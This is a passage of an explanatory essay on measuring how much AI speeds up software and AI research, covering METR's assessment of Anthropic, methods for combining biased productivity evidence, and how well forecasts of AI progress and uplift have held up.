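Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold by October therefore depends on how one reads the policy as well as on the data. METR's central figures fall a little short if AI has to account for the whole doubling, but they roughly meet the threshold if it is enough that progress has doubled and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra takes the second reading and concludes that the company had already crossed. Her summary of the policy supports that reading, since it requires only that AI be a plausible cause.

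METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible.

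METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The figure is consistent with METR's view that the July models might already have crossed the threshold.

The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, while METR's interval for the index runs from 1.5 to 2.8. No available measurement is precise enough to distinguish a company at 1.97 from one at 2. Anthropic's published estimates also changed with newer models. Mowshowitz recalls that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, put the acceleration at 1.5 or more, and that the documentation for a later Haiku model put it at about 1.7. A reader who saw only "not yet" in August could not have known how close to 2 the company thought it was.

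### What outsiders can check

Anthropic could redact anything non-public from METR's assessment, and METR could say where a redaction affected its conclusions. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. This material would let a reader test the 80% attribution and the absence of bottlenecks. It also includes the kind of forecast on which Anthropic based its 10 November announcement.

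Seeing the redacted evidence might not settle the matter. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to put it together. But with access to the evidence, other experts could at least have tried to interpret it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder for outsiders to check. He defended them by saying that the missing details could help other companies speed up. That would be a real harm if faster AI development is itself the danger. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would make the same argument, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

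Control over access can also shape an assessment in other ways. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR noted that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. During its review of the February report, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication, but it did not use that right and made no redactions.

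In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that companies report sensitive measures confidentially to governments or auditors, possibly as industry-wide totals. Their list includes how researchers divide their time, how companies allocate computing power, and how much of the research budget goes to equipment instead of people. They consider no single measure sufficient because each can miss part of the change. Data on researchers' time would directly narrow Kwa's estimate, and spending shares would be harder to inflate than lines of code.

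Mowshowitz supports the blunter approach of having Congress subpoena the unredacted report. Either approach would let people outside Anthropic and METR see the evidence without giving it to competitors, if the officials who receive it can keep it secret and know how to interpret it.

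## How to combine conflicting evidence

METR judged Anthropic's acceleration from benchmark scores, interviews and internal records that did not all agree. An evaluator at an ordinary software firm has a smaller version of this problem. Suppose a firm gave all its developers a coding agent in mid-2026. Before that, they spent 40% of their time coding, and in a survey they say they now code three times as fast. Between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, the number of developers stayed the same, the pull requests they submitted rose by 23%, and the work items they closed rose by 3%, from 1,000 to 1,030.

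The average of 200%, 23% and 3% is 75%, which measures nothing at all. The evaluator can get further like this:

1. Write down the quantity wanted, with the population, the tool version and the date.
2. Label each figure with the quantity it really measures and the comparison behind it.
3. State the likely direction of its bias, and why.
4. Turn it into an upper or lower limit on the quantity wanted, and write down the assumptions this requires.
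5. Combine only limits on the same quantity.
6. Report a range, together with its assumptions.

### What the firm's three figures measure

The firm wants to know how much more work its developers finished in the third quarter of 2026, with the agent version they had then, than they would have finished without it.

| Figure | What it measures | Likely error as a guide to finished work |
|---|---|---|
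| Coding three times as fast | Developers' beliefs about the coding they do now | Too high |
| 23% more pull requests | Changes submitted for review | Too high, unless pull requests have grown |
| 3% more closed items | Finished pieces of work, whatever their size | Too low if items have grown, too high if they have shrunk |

The survey figure covers only coding, so the evaluator has to convert it to an uplift on all work. If the other 60% of the work takes as long as before, the time-share formula gives 1/(0.6 + 0.4/3) = 1.36, an uplift of 36% on old tasks. The true figure is probably lower, because developers tend to overestimate how much time AI saves. If the 40% is instead the share of time developers spend coding with the agent, the same numbers give 0.6 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8, an uplift of 80% on new tasks. The evaluator needs to know which year the 40% comes from.

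The survey figure is also hard to reconcile with the pull requests. If developers still spent 40% of their time coding and worked three times as fast, they would write three times as much code. They submitted only 23% more pull requests, so either each one contains about 2.4 times as much work, coding now takes only 16% of their time, or they are not coding three times as fast.

### Triangulation

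For questions that no single method can settle, *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) recommends that epidemiologists compare approaches whose main sources of bias are unrelated, and state the expected direction of each bias. Ideally, some approaches overestimate the effect and others underestimate it. If their results still agree, bias is an unlikely explanation.

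One of their examples is how much lower blood pressure reduces heart disease. Drug trials found the smallest effect, studies that followed people for years found a larger one, and studies of people with genes for lower blood pressure found the largest. The known biases should have exaggerated the effect in the trials and the follow-up studies, so they could not explain why the genetic studies found a larger one. The length of exposure could explain it, because people had lower blood pressure for about 5 years in the trials, 13 in the follow-up studies and 55 in the genetic studies.

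Estimates of AI uplift can conflict for a similar reason. An agent can increase pull requests in its first week, while a large feature may take months to finish, so the firm's figures of 23% and 3% could both be accurate.

Agreement between sources can also be misleading. Lawlor and colleagues warn that running several statistical methods on one dataset is not triangulation, because the same errors in the data affect all of them. Likewise, if the firm's managers learned about the gains from their developers, surveying the managers as well as the developers adds little evidence.

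### Turning biased figures into limits

Manski (2026) argues in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that researchers with incomplete data should report the range of answers the data allow. Suppose the firm asks 200 developers whether the agent helps them finish more work, and 90 of the 120 who reply say yes. The true share is between 45% (90/200), if the other 80 would all have said no, and 85% (170/200), if they would all have said yes. The range is 40 points wide because 40% of the developers didn't reply, and surveying more people at the same response rate would not narrow it.

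Such ranges can be too wide to use. About 2% of the people METR emailed answered its survey, so a range covering everyone emailed would be 98 points wide. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that worst-case limits on an effect often include zero, and that the statistician William Cochran stopped using them in surveys because they were so conservative.

Assumptions narrow the range. If we assume the 80 people who didn't reply would have answered like the others, the share is exactly 75%, but people who like the agent may be more willing to reply. Manski uses the term "Law of Decreasing Credibility" for the principle that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible.

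Manski combines ranges by keeping only the values that all of them allow. In his example, data on three groups of patients, each treated by a different doctor, limit the groups' survival rates to 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If it is credible that all three groups have the same rate, that rate must be between 50% and 60%. The narrowest range, 40–70%, does not affect this result.

A figure that is almost certainly too high can still be useful as an upper limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) examines whether AI's help with research is enough to make AI progress accelerate by itself. It uses the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, while calling it very likely an overestimate. Even a true fourfold gain would mean that research productivity rose by only 9% for each point on Epoch AI's capabilities index, less than the 15% the paper estimates is required. A smaller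 gain would fall further short, so the overestimate doesn't change the answer, although the 15% depends on other uncertain numbers.

For the invented firm, the evidence gives these limits on the rise in finished work:

| Evidence | Limit | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Coding took 40% of developers' time | At most 67% | AI speeds up only coding, and each item needs the same mix of work as before |
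| They report coding three times as fast | At most 36% | The same, and they do not underestimate their speed |
| 23% more pull requests | At most 23% | The average pull request contributes no more finished work than before |
| 1,030 closed items against 1,000 | −6% to 12% | Items are the same size, and developers finish them independently of each other |

The last two rows also assume that the counts would have stayed the same without the agent. The range of −6% to 12% is a 95% confidence interval, and it is wide because a team's count varies from quarter to quarter even when nothing else changes.

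The firm can defend a range of −6% to 12% if its items have stayed the same size. If they may have grown, the top of the range rises to 23%, the upper limit from the pull requests. Chen and Stratton's upper limit for agents was also 12%, but it applies to the average of 718 firms. The evaluator could add it to the table only with good reason to think this firm is typical.

### The measurement that would narrow the range most

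The evaluator should next find out whether the items have become larger. A colleague or an AI model could estimate the size of all 2,030 items without seeing their dates. If the average size were unchanged, and item sizes varied about as much as working times did in Prechelt's data, the range would be −7% to 14%. This is slightly wider than −6% to 12% because item sizes vary as well as the count, but the firm would no longer have to assume that the average size had stayed the same.

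A trial of coding speed would take longer and might not help. It would lower the limit below 23% only if it found that developers code less than 1.9 times as fast with the agent. The firm should also check its older records, at no cost, to see whether the number of closed items was already growing. If it would have grown by 5% without the agent, the agent's estimated effect changes from a 3% gain to a 2% loss.

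### For and against a single average

Dozens of studies have been published, so an evaluator could also do a meta-analysis, which averages their effects and gives more weight to the more precise results. Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, registered their plan in advance and combined 16 results on productivity from 14 studies. To put hours and commits on one scale, they divided each difference by the standard deviation of the outcome. The average gain was 0.33 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.58. If working times vary as much as Prechelt found, that gain is about 17% of the average time.

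Fixed rules for including studies make it harder to cherry-pick them, and a meta-analysis can reveal patterns that no single study could. In one meta-analysis, the average gain was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and the last two were not significantly different from zero. The setting accounted for about 36% of the variation between studies.

The single average is much less useful. Chance explains very little of the variation between the results, and the true effects seem to differ so much that the effect in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from −0.6 to 1.3 standard deviations, from a substantial loss to a very large gain. The average also mixes nine studies of completion time with four that counted commits and one that counted lines of code. Wittig and colleagues did not calculate an average for this reason.

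They are right about the overall average, but comparing settings is still worthwhile, and so is averaging studies that measure the same thing, as Cui and colleagues did with their three Copilot experiments. Study quality also matters. Maier and colleagues found an average gain of 0.08 in studies with a lower risk of bias and 0.50 in the rest, though the difference was not statistically significant.

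### Vendors, sceptics and unpublished results

Many studies of coding tools come from companies that sell the tools. The best evidence on whether this affects results comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review of 75 papers, found that industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable results. If 50 out of 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. This may be partly because companies sponsor studies of products they already expect to work.

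Checking a study's methods may not reveal the problem. The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received the treatment). Medical Xpress (2017) lists other ways a sponsor can influence a result, including how researchers frame the question, which results they report and how they describe them. For example, a vendor could run a flawless trial that tests its coding tool only on small new programs.

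Sponsorship doesn't always inflate the measured effect. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* covers animal experiments with cholesterol-lowering drugs. The industry-sponsored studies estimated smaller effects, yet 18 of the 19 reached favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of the 28 others. Evaluators should therefore read a vendor's data before its conclusions.

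They should also judge independent studies by the same standards. Peng and colleagues had ties to Copilot's makers, but their randomised trial is good evidence about writing one small program. METR sells no coding tool, but it reported that its second trial gave an unreliable signal. A critic's interviews with ten unhappy developers would be weaker evidence than either trial.

Published data let others check a result. METR released the data from both its trials, so TFD could reanalyse the second and estimate a 25% speedup even for the developer who gained most. This openness is rare in medicine. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that only five of 409 industry-sponsored trials made their data available to others. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding.

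The evaluator should also ask who could have stopped publication. A vendor that runs ten trials of a useless tool has a 22% chance of getting a statistically significant gain in at least one, and it can publish only that one. Registering trials in advance makes this harder, because readers can see which results never appeared. Cui and colleagues reported Accenture's abandoned experiment even though its result was unfavourable to Copilot, which is a good sign.

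Conflicts of interest also arise inside firms. The manager who chose the agent will want it to succeed, so someone else should estimate the size of each work item.

### How quickly evidence expires

A trial measures the effect of the tools its participants used, and those tools change within months. METR estimates that AI time horizons double every 131 days, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for that estimate. At METR's estimated pace, time horizons have grown about 25-fold since April 2025, the middle of its first trial. Across the interval, the growth ranges from 14-fold to 52-fold.

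Uplift has probably changed far less. Maier and colleagues found that the average gain stayed about the same as they added studies published from 2022 to 2025. But a running average changes slowly, and a study's publication date is a poor guide to the age of the tools it tested. Cui and colleagues, for example, published results in 2025 from experiments in 2022 and 2023.

A newer, weaker study should take precedence over an older, more rigorous one when the effect has probably changed by more than the newer study's likely error. Suppose the firm can use either a 20-month-old randomised trial with a standard error of 5 percentage points, or a three-month-old comparison of its own teams with a standard error of 8 points and a possible bias of about 10. If the true effect changes by *d* points a month, the typical errors are roughly √(5² + (20*d*)²) for the trial and √(8² + 10² + (3*d*)²) for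 the comparison.

| Change in the true effect per month | Typical error of the old trial | Typical error of the new comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points | 7 points | 13 points |
| 0.5 points | 11 points | 13 points |
| 1 point | 21 points | 13 points |
| 2 points | 40 points | 14 points |

The newer evidence is the better guide if the effect changes by more than about 0.6 percentage points a month. In METR's first trial, the 16 developers took 19% longer with AI. In the second, the ten who returned took 18% less time, a change of about five points a month. Chance, the six missing developers and the altered conditions may explain much of that change, but even if only a fifth of it were real, the newer comparison would be the better guide. A fifth would not be enough if the newer figure could be wrong by 50 points, as a vendor's own productivity score might be.

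Some findings stay relevant longer than others. The 19% slowdown depended on the AI models of early 2025. The findings that people misjudge how much time AI saves and that reviewers have limited hours depend less on the model.

The firm can't simply wait for more data. If it counted closed items for a full year before adopting the agent and a full year after, and found the same 3% rise, the interval would narrow to between −1% and 8%. By then, at the pace METR reports, time horizons would have doubled almost three times, and the result would cover a mixture of old and new tools.

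It is also hard to keep collecting data on work without AI. METR notes that trials may become more expensive as the gap in effort between doing tasks by hand and doing them with AI grows. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests comparing people who use one model with people who use the next. The firm could do this by randomly choosing which teams get each upgrade first.

*A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* describes choosing complementary methods in advance instead of collecting existing evidence. Before the next upgrade, the firm could arrange to record how developers divide their time, count the items each team closes, and have someone estimate each item's size without knowing which teams had the new version.

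## Which forecasts have proved accurate

Evaluators may have to plan for a coding agent's successors before anyone can test them, so they rely on forecasts of benchmark scores, adoption, revenue or uplift. Since early 2025, forecasters have mostly underestimated scores and revenue, while their forecasts of uplift have sometimes been too high and sometimes too low.

### Benchmark scores

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, were furthest off. AI experts did better but also underestimated the pace of progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

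Some of the forecasts come from LEAP, a forecasting panel that Todd joined in August 2025. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems, he forecast that models would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more than most panellists expected. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but models had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

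AI researchers were even further off on new mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 of them, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and Todd notes that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had put the chance of AI solving a problem of that kind by the end of 2027 at 7%.

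Todd attributes his errors mainly to not knowing whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He often forecast a figure halfway between the old pace and the new one, but the new pace continued.

His comparison is informal. He mostly checks whether a group's central forecast was above or below the result, and some of his own early predictions were not formal forecasts. The benchmark questions also overlap, because one strong generation of models raises every score at once, so several misses are weaker evidence than they seem. Since progress was fast throughout the period, anyone who is always bullish would look skilled. He may also be too kind to company leaders, because he suggests that someone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well, which allows up to three times the stated period.

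Epoch AI checked a survey's median forecasts for the end of 2025 and found that most were close, so "almost everyone" is also too strong. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gives the same survey's figures for SWE-bench Verified.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
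| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 88% | 81% |

These respondents expected a higher FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 than Todd expected by the end of 2026. They were too optimistic only about SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark closest to ordinary software work. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of AI's near future, overestimated progress on that benchmark by more. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%.

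### Extending the time-horizon trend

METR originally estimated in March 2025 that time horizons (the length of task that AI completes half the time) doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. METR also noted that the pace might have risen in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months, but it had only six data points for this, according to *METR Time Horizons*.

Suppose a forecaster had started from GPT-5, which came out in August 2025 with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and had extended each trend by 15 months:

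| Doubling time | Expected horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 10 hours |
| 5 months | 18 hours |
| 3 months | 73 hours |

By November 2026 the best models could reportedly finish tasks of about 40 hours, a working week. That is within the range for the faster trend and four times what the seven-month trend implied. METR changed its tasks twice in between, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but those changes alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. A forecast based on the seven-month trend would therefore have been too low, although the forecaster would have had a good reason to choose that trend, since it rested on data going back to 2019.

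Forecasts for the stricter 80% horizon were also too low. Most LEAP panellists expected it to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but models reached that in April. Todd's forecast of six hours, however, appears to be on track.

*METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. Growth had shown no sign of slowing by November, but the forecast covers another year.

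### Revenue and adoption

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion by July. Even the AI 2027 scenario underestimated revenue. The largest AI company in the scenario earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion a year that month. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

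In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. Revenue measures what customers will pay, which can differ from how much they benefit. Most developers in METR's first trial kept using Cursor after it had slowed them down, and their subscriptions still count as revenue.

Adoption was also slightly faster than expected. Most panellists thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%.

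### Amodei's 90% of code

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a much bolder forecast about adoption on 10 March 2025. According to the transcript in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. He expected programmers to keep specifying what to build and said AI would make them more productive in the meantime, but he did not say by how much.

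He also did not say whose code he meant. The first deadline was 10 September 2025, and these are the closest available measurements:

| Code | AI's share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code at Anthropic | About 50% | October 2025 |
| Merged code at Anthropic | Over 80% | May 2026 |
| Code contributions at Anthropic | Over 90% | September 2026 |
| New code at Google | 50%, then 75% | Autumn 2025, April 2026 |
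| Code by 1,149 survey respondents | 42%, including code AI "significantly assisted" | 2025 |
| Pull requests on GitHub started by agents | 17%, then over 40% | March and September 2026 |

The October figure is an estimate from *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The Google and survey figures come from EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The GitHub figures come from Rojas's *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (2026).

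The forecast was therefore wrong for the industry and probably wrong for Anthropic, which took about 18 months to report 90%. In autumn 2025 Amodei told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that this applied to many teams, "not uniformly". Redwood Research concluded that the prediction was false for merged code but might have been nearly true if every throwaway script was counted.

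The twelve-month forecast is harder to judge. AI was not writing essentially all code by March 2026, but Amodei had only said it "may". Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), which revisited his remarks that month, was more lenient, saying that AI might well be writing 90% of all new lines. It added that much of this code was for apps and services that nobody would otherwise have written. Even a correct forecast of AI's share would therefore have been weak evidence of uplift.

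Redwood Research also estimated how much the miss should count against Amodei. It read his words as a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months, and so a 35% chance of a miss. Someone who had given a miss a 75% chance would have put 0.75/0.35, or about 2.1 times, as much probability on the outcome. That is a small lead, about 1.1 bits (log₂ 2.1). If two forecasters started out equally credible, it would take three independent results like this one to favour the better of them by about ten to one.

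### Experts' forecasts of METR's trial

METR's early-2025 trial is the clearest test of uplift forecasts. Eighty-eight economists and machine learning experts expected AI to cut developers' completion time by almost 40%, but developers took 19% longer with it. The economists were mostly academics and PhD students, and the machine learning experts included staff of leading AI companies. Becker and colleagues had told them about the study's design, the projects and how many of the developers had used AI tools before, so they knew what kind of experiment they were forecasting.

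They had little money at stake. Each expert named the ratio of time without AI to time with it and earned

$50 × (1 − (true ratio − guess)²)

or nothing if that was negative. About a third could earn twice as much. An economist who expected her group's average saving of 39% would have named 1.64. The true ratio was 0.84, so she received about $18 instead of $50.

The two groups' near-identical averages provide little more evidence than one average would, because both groups probably relied on the same published studies and impressive benchmark results. All 88 forecasts also concern one trial with 16 developers, so they are poor evidence of how well experts predict uplift in general. But chance in the trial can't explain the error, because even at the bottom of the confidence interval the economists would have been wrong by 41 percentage points.

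### Too little capability and too much uplift

People could expect too little of AI and too much of its effect on developers because the second forecast needs an extra assumption about how much work the developer has left. If an agent can do a share *c* of her work, and a share *k* of that time remains saved after she has written instructions and checked the results, then

uplift = 1 / (1 − *c* × *k*)

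Suppose a forecaster expects an agent to manage 30% of the work and, assuming that *k* is 1, predicts that the developer will work 1.43 times as fast. The agent actually manages 60%, but supervision and repairs use up nine-tenths of the time saved. The developer therefore saves only 6% of the original time and works 1.06 times as fast. The forecaster predicted nearly seven times the actual gain in speed, even though she expected the agent to manage only half as much work as it did.

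These numbers are invented. Nobody has scored the same people on both kinds of forecast. The LEAP panellists and METR's experts were different groups, so differences between them may explain some of the contrast.

The formula also shows why a discount estimated in 2025 could soon mislead. If the same agent becomes reliable enough that supervising it takes only a tenth of the time it saves, the developer works 2.2 times as fast, even though the agent can do no more of her tasks than before.

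### Research speed in AI 2027

Kokotajlo and colleagues published their scenario on 3 April 2025. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for the events it describes, though their median dates were somewhat later. In the scenario, AI makes a fictional AI company's algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026. In January 2027 the company's older agent could double the pace, and its newest one triples it. These figures account for the time that experiments take but exclude growth in computing power.

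Lifland and Kokotajlo, both co-authors of the scenario, graded its 2025 predictions in February 2026. Numerical measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later raised to about 75%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the figure at 70–90% in August. In the February grading, research speed was also behind the scenario's prediction. Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how much AI helped in early 2025, so their estimate for the end of the year was about the same as the scenario's starting value.

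That changed in November with METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their model's most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. These forecasters seem to have expected too little uplift in late 2026, whereas the experts in METR's trial had expected too much in early 2025.

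The scenario attributes about half of AI progress to algorithms, and its speedup factors apply only to that half. If the other half does not speed up, overall progress that is 1.7 times as fast roughly corresponds to algorithmic progress that is 2.4 times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.7). That is between the scenario's two figures for January 2027, so the speedup came about two months earlier than the scenario forecast.

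The uncertainty in METR's estimate is much larger than the difference between two months and five. METR would not have been surprised by an acceleration factor of 1.3 or 3. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, as METR guessed, algorithmic progress would be 1.5 or 4.2 times as fast. The first figure matches the scenario's description of early 2026, and the second is well above its figure for January 2027. The scenario could therefore be several months late or several months early.

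Lifland and colleagues now expect that during 2027 a company will probably be better off with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* instead forecasts that AI will speed up research engineering at leading companies by around 2x by early 2027, but that Anthropic's more ambitious prediction will prove clearly false by the middle of that year. The outcome of both forecasts is still unknown.

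### From longer tasks to a larger economy

Many forecasts of AI's effects start from the time-horizon trend and follow four steps. In a pilot study of such forecasts, METR (2025) noted that people still disagree significantly about what measures of AI's research ability imply.

| Step | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes ever longer tasks | Good: horizons have grown faster than the original trend | The pace continues, including on work that programs can't score |
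| Researchers therefore work faster | Mixed: large gains in staff reports, small or uncertain ones in trials | A given task length corresponds to a given speed-up |
| AI therefore improves faster | Limited: METR's estimate for one company | More research labour can make up for limited computing power |
| The economy therefore grows faster | Weak: no large effect on output or employment so far | Firms turn the extra work into things customers want |

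A forecaster who is 80% confident in each step, given the ones before it, should be only 41% confident in the last.

Predicting faster research from task length depends heavily on judgement. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) extends METR's trend until AI can do any coding task that a leading company's best engineer can. Lifland and colleagues later admitted that nobody knows which time horizon this corresponds to, or whether any finite one does. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he required from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With horizons doubling every four months, that change alone brings his forecast date forward by about six months.

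In August the group switched to a method that extrapolates uplift itself. If AI now makes programmers *u* times as fast, and the excess over 1 doubles every *d* months, the time until they are 20 times as fast is

months = *d* × log₂(19 / (*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo's values, *u* = 2 and *d* = 5, give 21 months, or May 2028. He thinks that at that speed-up a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. The calculation makes the link explicit, but it requires a reliable figure for present uplift. If *u* is 1.2 instead, the wait is 33 months, and if *u* is 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026, the wait is 13 months.

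That same spring, Todd accepted an outside estimate that the fourfold gain researchers reported was actually about 1.6x. Since research also needs computing power, he expected overall AI progress to be only about 1.2 times as fast. METR's figures for Anthropic that autumn imply progress 1.7 times as fast. AI may have improved enough in the meantime to explain the difference, or one of the estimates may be wrong.

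Most forecasters, including Todd, did not expect large effects on national output or employment by now, and they were right. They deserve only modest credit, because productivity statistics tend to show a new technology's effects late, and the 718 firms Chen and Stratton studied turned little of their extra code into finished work.

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by less than 1% in total over ten years. He multiplied the share of work that AI would take on by the average cost saving, which he based on early experiments. Tamkin and McCrory used a similar calculation with larger inputs and arrived at about 18%. Neither forecast can be settled until the mid-2030s. Flat productivity in 2026 is consistent with both, because the higher one assumes that firms take ten years to adopt the tools. Acemoglu's forecast is most likely to be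 wrong in its inputs, since the experiments tested much weaker AI.

### Tests for trusting a forecast

The forecasts above failed, or escaped checking, for reasons that an evaluator can look for in advance.

1. *Does the forecast name a quantity and a date that other people can check?* Amodei's did not specify whose code. Numbers can be ambiguous too. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that time horizons had grown at 0.66 times the pace of a curve published with AI 2027, but the curve contained an error, and against the intended one the pace was 1.04.
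2. *Has the forecaster made scored predictions of the same kind?* Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Its technical predictions, such as chatbots that reason in notes to themselves, held up, while most of those about politics and culture did not. A good record on benchmarks is likewise weak evidence about uplift.
3. *If the forecast goes from a score to an effect, does it state the link?* The uplift formula with *u* and *d* does, so anyone who doubts that programmers are already twice as fast can put in another value.
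4. *Could the forecast turn out wrong before anyone has to act on it?* A statement that something "may" happen can't. Lifland and colleagues had published probabilities, so readers could see how badly the model had done, and they said themselves that it had been wrong.

A company can apply these tests to a vendor's forecasts. The firm that closed 3% more work items after adopting an agent had a confidence interval from −6% to 12%. If its vendor predicted that the next version would raise closed items by 5% within a quarter, the firm could not tell whether the forecast was right, because its counts vary by more than that on their own. It should ask the vendor for the probability of a detectable gain, such as 20% more closed items, or agree to judge the 5% gain over several years.
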